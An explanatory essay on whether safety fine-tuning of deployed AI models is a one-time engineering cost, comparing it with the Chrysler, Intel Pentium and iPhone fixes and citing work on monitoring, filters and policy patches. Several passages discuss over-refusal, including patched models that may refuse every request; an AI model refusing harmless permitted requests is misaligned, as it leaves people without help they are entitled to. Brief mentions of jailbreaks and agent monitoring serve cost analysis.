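# Is safety fine-tuning of deployed AI models a one-time engineering cost?

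## One-time costs, recurring costs and safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model to make harmful behaviour less likely. Non-recurring engineering (NRE) is the one-time cost of researching, designing, developing and testing a product or a change to it. Safety fine-tuning looks like an example, because the developer pays for the extra training once and every copy of the corrected model benefits. The question is whether the comparison holds for a model that people already use, including when the developer does not control some of the copies.

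### What counts as non-recurring

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a guide to estimating the cost of large programmes. GAO's *Recurring, Nonrecurring, Fixed, and Variable Costs* classes as nonrecurring all the effort of developing an item and qualifying it (showing by testing that the design meets its requirements), from setting requirements through design and analysis to verification. Nonrecurring costs include prototypes, production tooling, and software that engineers write and test before the system goes into routine operation. Recurring costs are repeated as a firm makes items or performs services. They include building each unit, supplying spares and paying engineers to support production.

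For computer chips, *ChipletPart* (2025), a paper on dividing a processor into smaller pieces of silicon, lists design verification, physical layout and software licences as one-time costs, and wafers, assembly and test as recurring ones. Testing is therefore both a one-time and a recurring cost, because a firm verifies a design once but tests the chips for as long as it makes them.

Software is harder to classify. GAO counts software development before routine operation as a nonrecurring cost, and the upkeep of production support software as a recurring one. A correction to an AI model already in use resembles both, because it is a distinct piece of development work but happens during operation, when upkeep is normal. One correction may well be a one-time project, but a developer that has to make a new one every few months has a recurring maintenance cost, even if it treats each correction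 as a separate project.

Bradbery, Newnes and Mileham (2008), in *Estimation of non recurring costs in manufacturing*, warn that in financial statements "non-recurring" refers to unusual charges such as redundancies and reorganisations. That sense does not apply here.

### Time and quantity

People often confuse whether a cost is one-time or recurring with whether it changes with the number of units produced. Economists use "fixed cost" for a cost that stays the same however many units a firm makes, and "marginal cost" for the extra cost of one more unit. Macmillan's *Chapter summary*, from an economics textbook, defines both terms by output and does not mention how often a cost is incurred.

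GAO distinguishes fixed costs from one-time costs. Its example of a fixed cost is the rent on a facility, which recurs but does not depend on output. US procurement law instead ties recurring costs to output. *17.103 Definitions* (2025), part of the federal rules on multi-year contracts, defines them as costs that "vary with the quantity being produced". A 2025 rewrite of the rules, shown beside the old wording in the law firm Schwabe's comparison, *Part 17* (2025), adds that they are also the ongoing expenses of production and maintenance. Rent does not clearly fit that definition, since it is ongoing but does not vary with quantity. Bradbery and colleagues also treat recurring costs as proportional to production volume.

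Treating recurring costs as if they rise with output causes little error in a factory, where most recurring costs are labour and materials. It causes more error with AI models. An annual safety audit, for example, costs the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Suppose a chipmaker pays $1 million a year for such an audit and sells 10 million chips in all. The audits add 50 cents to the average cost of a chip if the sales take five years and a dollar if they take ten, even though the number of chips and the cost of making each one stay the same.

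A one-time cost can also grow with the number of units, as when a recall requires one repair for each car on the road. Chrysler avoided such a bill by correcting a transmission fault with new firmware. Engineers call this focused NRE, a small one-time outlay on an existing product that avoids a much larger cost.

### Cost per unit

Let F be the one-time cost, N the number of units and v the marginal cost, which for simplicity stays constant. Then

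cost per unit = F/N + v.

*Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing specialised AI chips, uses the same formula and counts photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits), validation hardware and software adaptation among the one-time costs. For a chip with a one-time cost F of $10 million and a marginal cost v of $5, making 100,000 units adds $100 of one-time cost to each chip, for a total of $105. At 10 million units, the one-time cost adds only $1 per chip, for a total of $6. The marginal cost stays at $5, so the cost per chip never falls below that, however large the production run.

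Spreading F over the units in this way is amortisation. A firm can also spread it over a period of time. Schwabe's comparison includes a worked example for a five-year government contract in which nonrecurring costs make up 10 percent of the price. If the price is $100 million, the supplier has $10 million of one-time spending to recover. The contract's requirements fall 30 percent in the first year, 30 in the second, then 20, 10 and 10, and the supplier recovers its spending in the same proportions. If the government cancels after one year, the supplier has recovered $3 million and $7 million is still outstanding. The outstanding amount falls to $4 million after two years, $2 million after three and $1 million after four. Amortising the cost of a safety fix, like that of a production line, requires a forecast of how long the spending will stay useful.

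The break-even volume is the number of units at which revenue has covered all costs. VCU Pressbooks' *15.7 Breakeven Analysis* calculates it as fixed costs divided by the margin on each unit (price less variable cost). If the chip above sells for $25, the margin is $20 and the firm breaks even at 500,000 chips. Bradbery and colleagues give the example of aerospace, where production runs can last decades and a project with a late break-even point burns cash for years.

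In practice, a firm can often spend more once to spend less on every unit. Zhang and Shen (2026), in *NoP Generator*, modelled this for Nvidia's GA100 graphics processor. Their software redesigned the package (the processor with its memory and connections) as a set of smaller dies for three production volumes. The costs are the model's estimates, not Nvidia's figures. The last three columns below apply the formula to each design at each volume.

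| Design made for | One-time cost | Recurring cost per package | Cost each at 10,000 | Cost each at 1 million | Cost each at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | $51.14m | $1,800.00 | $6,914 | $1,851 | $1,801 |
| 1 million units | $56.45m | $1,735.42 | $7,380 | $1,792 | $1,736 |
| 100 million units | $174.43m | $1,707.25 | $19,150 | $1,882 | $1,709 |

Each design is the cheapest at the volume it was made for. The design that costs the most to develop needs about $118 million more in one-time spending than the middle one and saves $28.17 per package, so it becomes cheaper overall only after about 4.2 million packages. This break-even calculation uses avoided cost instead of revenue, which makes it the relevant one for a safety fix, since a fix may bring in no revenue. The case for paying for it then depends on the harm and expense it prevents and on how many copies it reaches.

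### Model weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. It then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

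The model weights are the numbers that the program multiplies by. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, a page from the OECD's AI observatory, describes them as parameters that developers optimise during training and fine-tuning. A large model has billions of them, stored in a file, and they determine how it behaves. Any tendency to refuse requests for help with poisons is spread across a great many weights. The file has no line that forbids such help, so a developer cannot rewrite a faulty rule, as a programmer might with firmware, and usually trains the model further instead.

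Training adjusts the weights by small steps. The developer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and works out how that error, the "loss", would change if each weight were slightly larger. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight).

The first round of training starts from random weights and uses an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning costs much less because it starts from the weights that round produced and uses far less data.

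One way to fine-tune a model is to collect requests, pair each with the answer the developer wants and train the model to make that answer more probable. A common measure of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the wanted answer. Raising the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, lowers the loss on that token from about 1.6 to about 0.1. For safety, the examples pair dangerous requests with refusals. They also need to pair harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, with helpful answers. Otherwise the model is likely to over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests because of a safety measure.

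The other common way is to train on preferences between answers. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, or another model working from written guidelines, marks the better one. Judging is often easier than writing, especially where no single answer is ideal. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these judgements to train a separate scoring model. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the scoring model's predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

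1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

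Either method usually produces a new set of weights that is the same size as the old one and costs no more to run. Developers pay to collect the examples or judgements, run the training and test the result. Testing can be a large part of the work, because the same weights serve many tasks and an adjustment meant for one kind of request can change the answers to others. In GAO's terms this work is development and qualification, and another copy of the new weights costs almost nothing, so the comparison with NRE looks sound so far.

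Inference, the process of running a model to answer requests, uses computing power every time. The Miami Herald's *Broadcom, OpenAI deal hit as infrastructure costs take center stage* contrasts the recurring cost of inference with the one-time expense of training. Some safety measures also run during inference. A separate filter that screens each request, for example, makes every answer slightly more expensive, so its total cost grows with use, unlike the cost of fine-tuning.

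According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users send requests to those servers, which run the model and return only its answers. Once a safety fix is ready, the developer can replace the weights, and the next request from any user goes to the corrected model, unless the developer keeps an older version running for customers who depend on it.

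An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A company can run it on its own machines without further contact with the developer. It can also fine-tune the model by the methods above, producing a derivative model, one made by modifying another model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with decentralising power and enabling safety research, but notes their greater potential for misuse. The developer also gives up much of its control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of these models, points out that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards.

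These models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) in 2025, according to the OECD page. The Singapore Consensus reports that the most advanced of them trail the leading proprietary models by only several months.

In the cost formula, hosted and open-weight models differ first in N, the number of running copies. The developer of a hosted model knows N because it runs the copies itself or has an agreement with the partner that does. The developer of an open-weight model may know how many times it was downloaded, but one download can become a thousand copies, and nobody has to report them.

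## When a software fix replaces a mechanical repair

A carmaker usually knows how many of its vehicles are on the road and their serial numbers, so it can estimate in advance whether new software will cost less than a mechanical repair. If it will, the money spent developing the software counts as focused NRE.

Let N be the number of units in the field, F the one-time cost of developing and testing the fix, r the cost of installing it on one unit and m the cost of repairing one unit mechanically. The software fix pays when

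F + rN < mN.

The software fix saves money when F is less than (m − r)N, the saving per unit multiplied by the number of units. Suppose the software costs $2 million to develop and $50 per car to install, and the mechanical repair costs $300 per car. The software then saves $250 per car, so it breaks even at 8,000 cars and saves a net $73 million across 300,000. If installing the software cost as much as the repair, the manufacturer would never recover the $2 million, however many cars it fixed.

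Software does not always spare every unit the mechanical repair. If a share p of the units needs both, the total cost is F + rN + pmN, and the fix pays when

F + rN < (1 − p)mN.

### Chrysler's 2016 recall

In July 2016 FCA US, formerly Chrysler, recalled 323,361 cars in the United States and about 86,500 abroad because their nine-speed automatic transmissions could lose drive without warning (FCA US, *Statement*, 2016). A supplier had not crimped some of the metal terminals tightly enough onto their wires in the transmission's wire harness.

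A bad crimp could intermittently raise the circuit's electrical resistance. The car's diagnostic system then registered a fault, and the transmission shifted into neutral. The engine kept running but no longer drove the wheels, possibly in traffic, until the driver stopped and restarted it. In a chronology for the safety regulator, FCA US (2016) counted 3,981 warranty claims that might be related to the problem and said it knew of no accidents or injuries.

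FCA US's *Safety Recall S55 / NHTSA 16V-529 Transaxle Range Sensor Wire Harness* (2016), the company's instructions to dealers, describes the remedy. New software changed what happened when the bad crimp failed but left the crimp in place. When the transmission detected high resistance, it now went into a single fixed gear and a warning light came on, so the driver could still get to a dealer, who would replace the harness. Dealers also replaced the harness during the recall if the car had already stored one of the relevant fault codes, which the company expected for about 5 percent of the cars.

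Reprogramming a car took half an hour of labour. A technician connected a battery charger and a diagnostic tool, then loaded new software into two control modules. Replacing the harness took 2.7 to 3.0 hours, depending on the model, because the technician had to drain the transmission and remove its front cover and the valve body, the block that directs fluid to the clutches. The technician then refilled the transmission, checked the fluid level at operating temperature and road-tested the car. The table applies the lowest of these labour times to the company's rounded figure of 323,400 US cars.

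| Plan | Cars | Hours per car | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual plan: software only | 307,230 | 0.5 | 153,615 |
| Actual plan: software and new harness | 16,170 | 2.7 | 43,659 |
| Actual plan: all cars | 323,400 | – | 197,274 |
| Software and new harness for every car | 323,400 | 2.7 | 873,180 |
| New harness for every car, no software | 323,400 | 2.2 | 711,480 |

The actual plan needed about 197,000 hours of labour, while replacing every harness would have needed at least 873,000. The second figure slightly overstates the labour for a purely mechanical recall, which could have skipped the reprogramming included in the allowance of 2.7 hours per car. Subtracting half an hour per car leaves about 711,000 hours, still more than three and a half times what the actual plan needed.

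These figures leave out the cost of parts and of developing the software. Including parts would increase the software's advantage, because every harness job also needed a new harness, a set of seals and about three quarts of transmission fluid. Including development would reduce it, though probably not by enough to matter. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 514,000 hours of labour that the actual plan saved over a purely mechanical recall would have cost about $51 million. Developing the software would have had to cost more than that to make the actual plan more expensive than the mechanical one.

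FCA US also spent money finding the cause. It tested returned harnesses under sudden temperature changes, and in April 2016 it reproduced one of the fault codes by installing a suspect transmission in a taxi. This spending doesn't count toward either side of the comparison, because the company had to find the cause whichever repair it chose.

How much the software saved depends on what the company would have done without it. Replacing only the bad harnesses would have taken the least labor. At 2.2 hours each, replacing 16,170 of them would take about 36,000 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to reprogram the whole fleet. But dealers had no easy way to find them. The harness sits inside the transmission, and the high resistance was intermittent. The company's tests also showed that the resistance drifted over time, so a car could pass an inspection and fail a year later. With the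 new software, a bad crimp would trigger a warning light, so dealers could wait for the light.

Harnesses were also scarce. FCA US told owners in an interim letter, *Important Safety Recall S55 / NHTSA 16V-529*, that the parts for a permanent remedy were not yet available, and later limited how many harnesses a dealer could order. It would have had far more trouble supplying 323,000 harnesses than 16,000.

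### The popular version of the story

*Update Required for Chrysler's 9-Speed Gearbox* (Boucher-Gaulin, 2014) reported on new software for Jeep Cherokees that shifted badly, sometimes into the wrong gear. The update was optional, and owners who liked the way their car shifted could skip it without risk of damage. The article is cited for the usual Chrysler story, in which the company spent a trivial sum on firmware and saved tens of millions of dollars in mechanical repairs, but it covers a different event, two years before the recall, and gives no figure for savings.

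The labour estimate above makes tens of millions of dollars a believable figure for the 2016 recall. The popular story may therefore attach roughly the right number to the wrong update, but the number is not a documented saving.

Chrysler kept revising this gearbox's software, although the story also makes the fix sound final. According to autoevolution, a 2014 bulletin was already the company's second attempt at reprogramming it. That bulletin covered more than 100,000 Cherokees, both unsold cars and those whose owners complained. Dealers were told to drive each car for 100 minutes after installing the software, more than three times as long as the whole reprogramming job took in the 2016 recall.

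Chrysler issued another bulletin in December 2014. In February 2015, Autoblog (2015) reported a further update, meant to prevent durability problems in the Cherokee and the Chrysler 200. Chrysler Group's *Flash* (2015), a June service bulletin, replaced the December one and listed more symptoms. Another bulletin followed in August. FCA US's *Flash* (2016) replaced both in April 2016, adding fault codes and a fix for rough downshifts. The recall began three months later.

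Most of this work dealt with shift quality and with fault codes unrelated to crimps, so it doesn't show that the recall software failed. But there were four bulletins in about sixteen months, though not all of them applied to every engine, so the gearbox software as a whole looks like maintenance even if the fix for the bad crimp looks like a one-time project. Every release had its own development cost, and every installation took labour. The 2015 and 2016 bulletins each allowed dealers 0.3 hours for reprogramming, though the download took only about four minutes. Three such updates to one car add up to 0.9 hours, nearly twice the time allowed for the recall.

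### Intel's replacement of the Pentium

Software could address the Chrysler fault because it already controlled how the gearbox responded to the fault. Intel did not have that advantage in 1994 with the Pentium, its leading processor for personal computers, because the chip divided numbers using a lookup table built into its circuits. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. Only about one in nine billion random divisions used a wrong entry, and the error usually appeared in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

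Modern processors can often work around a fault of this kind with new microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip's operations. The Pentium's microcode was in read-only memory, so Intel could not change it after the chip left the factory. Intel had found the fault in its own tests by May 1994 and redesigned the circuit. The redesign was ordinary one-time engineering, and it corrected every chip made from the new design but not the chips already in people's computers.

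Intel considered the flaw trivial and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of bad publicity and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers, Intel (1994) announced on 20 December that any owner could have a free replacement on request, at any time in the life of the computer. Intel's 1994 annual report lists a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the chips.

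That sum is less than m multiplied by N, since few owners of a working computer will bother to have its processor changed. When Intel offered replacements, analysts disagreed widely about how many owners would ask for one. Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* quotes one who expected 8 million flawed chips, requests for 4 million of them and a cost of up to $200 each, or $800 million in all. Another put the bill at $150 million to $200 million. Months later, according to MathWorks' *The Pentium Papers* (2016), owners had made very few requests. A mechanical repair that people have to ask for can therefore cost much less than the test suggests, while the development cost of a software fix stays the same however few people install it.

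Intel's customers also had costs that the charge leaves out. A Gartner analyst estimated that companies would spend $31 to $289 per computer to find the flawed machines and replace the chip, even though the chip itself was free.

MathWorks, which makes the mathematical program MATLAB, helped devise a software workaround. Before each division, the code checked the divisor for digit patterns that could trigger the fault. If it found one, it multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which left the answer unchanged but avoided the bad entries. F was tiny, because the code took fewer than a dozen lines. Installation was harder, because somebody had to build the workaround into every program that did division, and users then had to get the new versions. MathWorks did this for MATLAB, and Intel worked with the group that devised the code to offer it to other software makers, but Intel could not install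 it on its customers' machines.

The next processor in the line, the Pentium Pro of 1995, had microcode that Intel could patch. A computer could load up to 60 corrected microinstructions each time it started. Intel had added the feature for testing and debugging, and after the division fault it saw that the feature would also be useful for repairs. Manufacturers have since used microcode patches against serious problems such as Spectre, a security weakness in many processors. For faults that microcode can fix, the cost of correcting one more chip fell from the price of a replacement to almost nothing, because Intel had already paid to make the design patchable.

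### Apple's slower iPhones

Apple ended up with a large bill even though it could fix its product with a software update that was cheap to install. An aging iPhone battery sometimes cannot supply the burst of power that the processor needs, and the phone shuts down. According to the D.C. Attorney General, Apple released an update in January 2017 that prevented these shutdowns by reducing the phone's performance. That update and later ones affected seven models, from the iPhone 6 to the 7 Plus.

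Like Chrysler, Apple left the weak part in place and used new software to make its failure less disruptive. But owners of recalled Cherokees saw a warning light and then got a free harness, while iPhone owners got a slower phone and had to pay $79 for a new battery if the warranty had run out. Many did not know that a new battery would help. The attorneys general of 33 states and the District of Columbia alleged that Apple used the updates to conceal the problem when it should have disclosed it and replaced the batteries.

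Apple apologised in December 2017. *Apple Responds to iPhone Battery Controversy* (Nusca, 2017) quotes the company's letter, in which Apple admitted that some users might see "longer launch times for apps and other reductions in performance". Apple denied that it had ever deliberately shortened a product's life to sell new ones. It cut the price of a battery to $29 and promised software that would tell users more about their battery's condition.

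The test at the start of this section counts only the manufacturer's costs. Let d be the loss that the fix causes to each user. Counting users as well, the fix pays when

F + (r + d)N < mN.

For the iPhone, F and r were probably negligible per phone, so we only need to compare d with m. If the price of a battery is a rough guide to m, the update was better than a repair for anyone who would rather have had a slower phone than spend $79, or $29 after the price cut. There must have been many such people, since some barely noticed the change and a slow phone is better than one that switches itself off. The update was worse than a repair for someone who took the slowness as a sign of old age and bought a new phone. The attorneys general alleged that Apple sold millions of phones to people who wanted their speed back.

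Apple eventually bore some of the cost. It agreed to pay $113 million to settle with the states and up to $500 million in a separate settlement with consumers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020). Together the settlements could reach $613 million, which is more than Intel's charge for the Pentium before adjusting for inflation. Apple admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement with the states, Fortune (2020) reported. It agreed to notify users when an update materially affects performance and to show them the state of their battery. The published terms left Apple free to keep slowing phones as long as it told users.

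In Britain, consumer advocate Justin Gutmann is suing Apple for up to £1.6 billion on behalf of about 24 million iPhone users. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Apple called the case "baseless" and denied that the batteries were defective, apart from those in a small number of iPhone 6s phones. In 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal struck out part of the claim and let the rest continue (One Essex Court, *Competition class action against Apple partially struck out*). The tribunal was still issuing rulings in the case that July (*Mr Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc*, 2026).

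### Four conditions for a clean case

The 2016 recall is a much clearer example of focused NRE than either of these, partly because the fault was bounded. FCA US traced it to harnesses that the supplier made between October 2012 and September 2014. The supplier then changed the crimp specification and set up its machinery to run only when the crimp's height and width were right, so it stopped making bad harnesses. The symptoms were also limited, with four fault codes pointing to the bad crimp in cars with the old software. The engineers only had to change how the gearbox responded to one electrical condition, and they could test that response directly without worrying about undiscovered faults.

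FCA US also knew which cars it had to repair. Its count changed. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-529* (2016) listed 412,981 cars for the regulator, close to the worldwide total, while the reports for 2017 used 329,540. But dealers could look up any car by its identification number, and the company could write to the owner and track repairs. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 16V-529* (2018) shows that by the end of 2017 dealers had dealt with 254,386 cars, or 77 percent, including some they inspected and found didn't need repair. About 75,000 cars remained more than a year after the letters went out. FCA US could not make the owners bring them in, but it knew which cars they were.

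The fix also has to last. If a manufacturer has to develop and install it k times, the cost becomes k(F + rN), and a large saving can disappear. Leaving development costs aside, dealers in this recall could have reprogrammed every car three more times and still used less labour than a purely mechanical recall, though a fourth repeat would have used more. The instructions didn't require any repeats. Dealers were to accept the corrected version of the software or any later one, which suggests that FCA US expected to keep the correction whenever it revised the gearbox software for other reasons.

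Finally, the manufacturer would otherwise have paid for the repair. FCA US offered the recall free of charge, so it paid for both the software and the harnesses and had good reason to compare them honestly. When Intel stopped requiring customers to prove they needed a replacement, the cost of the flaw moved from them to the company. Owners of iPhones out of warranty paid for their own batteries, so Apple had no repair bill to avoid on those phones, and the slower performance did not appear as a cost in its accounts until the lawsuits arrived.

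## What it costs to correct a deployed model

To correct its gearbox, Chrysler had to find the fault, write new software and test it, but it didn't have to debate what a gearbox is for. An AI developer pays for the same kinds of work when it corrects a model that people already use, and it also has to decide what the model should do instead. Even psychiatrists don't always agree, for example, on what a chatbot should write to someone who believes that passing aircraft are putting thoughts into their head.

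### The steps of a safety fix

Some steps consist mostly of people's time and others mostly of computing.

| Step | People's work | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Find and measure the fault | Read complaints and flagged conversations, attack the model | Screen conversations, run automated attacks |
| Describe the desired behaviour | Write rules and settle disagreements | Very little |
| Collect examples | Write and rate answers | Generate answers to rate |
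| Train | Choose data and settings | Nearly all of the work |
| Test | Review difficult cases | Run and grade thousands of answers |
| Release | Decide and document | Copy new files to the servers |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one such correction. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model. It had trained the new version to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, talk of suicide and self-harm, and users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

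Faults of this kind are hard to find because the conversations in which they appear are rare. OpenAI estimated that one in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an automated detector catches 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million messages, it catches 90 of the 100 real cases and flags almost 10,000 others. Reviewers then have to be paid to read about 112 flagged messages for each real case they find, even if the detector itself is cheap to run.

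Developers use software to reduce how much people have to read. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work on its own systems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, this monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method that would find at least as much as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It marked the goal complete in October, after building an automated system.

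Describing the desired behaviour still takes people. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, and asked outside experts to review them. Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models and advised on the approach. When clinicians judged whether a response was acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A developer that hires more raters still has to choose between their conflicting views before training on them.

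OpenAI gives no costs. At an assumed $150 an hour, the time of 170 clinicians would have cost $51,000 if each worked two hours, and $510,000 if each worked 20. Either sum would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, and neither includes the cost of its own staff.

The company measured the result in three ways.

| Area | Undesired responses in live use | Automated test: share of good responses, August to October | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o |
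|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | Down 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer undesired responses |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | Down about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

The estimates from live use come closest to what users experienced, though the figure for suicide and self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards introduced alongside the new model. The automated tests overstate the everyday difference because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures reflect other changes besides the October fix. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guides could go unnoticed in both.

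A developer also has to check behaviour that it did not mean to change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 kinds of disallowed content. The October version did better on 12 and slightly worse on extremism, where its score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer needs to run such tests, because training on conversations about delusions could unexpectedly affect answers to trivia questions.

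The content tests would not reveal over-refusal, because they check that the model did not produce disallowed material, and a needless refusal passes. OpenAI looked more directly at ordinary use when it later added "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

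### New weights, new instructions and filters

OpenAI corrected the August model by releasing a new version and left the old one unchanged. It labelled the two versions by date. After devising new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, it ran them on the August version too, which required a working copy of that version. But ChatGPT's users saw an update to the same default model. Other developers may handle versions differently.

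A developer can also correct a hosted model without changing its weights. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the developer places before each conversation. This needs no training, but the model has to process the instructions every time. A filter takes more work to build and also runs on every request. Anthropic uses such a filter to check its own agents' actions before they are carried out. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 the filter blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion actions, so Anthropic ran roughly 47,000 checks for each action it blocked.

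OpenAI also changed which model answers some messages. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reasoning usually takes more computing, so this kind of fix has a recurring cost that grows with the number of sensitive messages.

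By the end of October, OpenAI had combined the new weights with this rerouting, wider access to crisis hotlines, and reminders to take breaks. The correction therefore had a one-time cost and an ongoing cost that lasts as long as people use the product.

### The policy-patching experiment

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tests a fix that falls between a system prompt and fine-tuning. A model converts each token to a list of numbers. The patch adds 50 extra lists before the user's request, and training changes only the numbers in those lists, not the model's weights. The lists work like an instruction but need not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size.

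The patch learns from a second, safer model, called the reference model. The researchers first trained the patch to make the original model imitate the reference model's answers. Then they used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, with the reference model's answer preferred over the original model's. They threw out pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the preferred one was unsafe. Both stages were necessary because imitation alone gave fluent text that was still toxic, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing.

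The team tried the method on seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion weights, all small by current standards. To measure toxicity, they gave three of the models text openings that tend to lead to abusive language and had each model continue every opening 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Original | With the instruction "Generate safe responses" | With the patch | Reference model |
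|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The patch did far better than the written instruction, and on two of the models it did better than the reference model it had learned from. The instruction was only three words long, so a carefully written system prompt might have narrowed the gap.

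Patching also made all three models' writing less fluent by the paper's measure. In a separate run, Aya-23's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 49.4 to 44.0 percent, while the two Llama models' scores fell by less than a point.

A second set of patches, against gender bias, almost eliminated gendered words, but examples from Vicuna-7B suggest that they did so by making the model's output generic. Asked to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched model wrote both times that the friend "is very social and outgoing".

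The third set of patches taught models to refuse harmful requests. Before patching, the models complied with 68 to 70 percent of 320 such requests, and afterwards they complied with none. The patches also stopped every jailbreak in a test of three attack methods. But the researchers had first made these models unusually compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions, and they trained the patches on refusals. They did not report whether the patched models still answered harmless questions, so the drop to zero could mean that the models refused everything.

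The computing costs look very low. Fine-tuning the reference version of Llama-2-7B took 24,576 preference pairs and about 96 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the original fine-tuning cost about $96 and the patch about $1.70. The difference would pay for about an hour of an engineer's time, and neither figure includes staff. The patch figure also excludes the search for a good recipe, in which the team tried three patch lengths, three training settings and two starting points. For models of this size, staff are almost certainly the larger expense. Computing costs matter much more for the largest models, whose training runs are far bigger.

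The patch also took little compute because it used a public reference model that already existed. A developer that had to make its own would need about 96 GPU-hours for the reference model and another 1.7 for the patch, slightly more than if it released the reference model instead.

The method makes more sense when one reference model serves several products. If fine-tuning each of k models would cost 96 GPU-hours, the comparison is

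96 + 1.7k against 96k.

For ten models, that is 113 GPU-hours compared with 960. The experiment gives some support for sharing a reference model this way, because patches trained on answers from a different model family worked about as well, and sometimes better. Patched Llama-2 produced toxic text for 18.3 percent of the openings when the patch was trained using its own family's reference model, and for 8.3 percent when it was trained using Aya-23's.

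Arif and colleagues also measured how much compute the patch uses at inference. Its extra lists make the model do about 2.5 percent more work, whereas fine-tuned weights of the same size add none. The patch saves about 94 GPU-hours of training compared with fine-tuning, but the extra work cancels that saving once the model has run for about 3,800 GPU-hours. One GPU would take more than five months to run that long, but a hundred would take less than two days, so on a busy model the patch soon uses more compute in total than fine-tuning would have.

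A developer might still choose a patch for speed, because it is ready in hours and the 4.71-megabyte file is easy to send to customers who run their own copies. But patches for different faults did not combine well. With a patch trained only against toxicity, Llama-2 produced toxic text for 43 percent of the openings in this part of the experiment. The figure was 85 percent after the team trained a patch on toxicity, then gender bias, then refusing harmful requests. It was 93 percent when the team stacked separate patches and 99 percent when it averaged them.

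### Anthropic's 6 percent

Developers rarely publish what safety work costs them, but Anthropic has estimated the share of its computing that safety work uses. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that laboratories report how they divide their computing.

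The figure is a share, so it depends on everything else Anthropic was running that week. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing. If the company starts a training run that adds 50 units, the share falls to 4 percent, even though the safety work hasn't changed.

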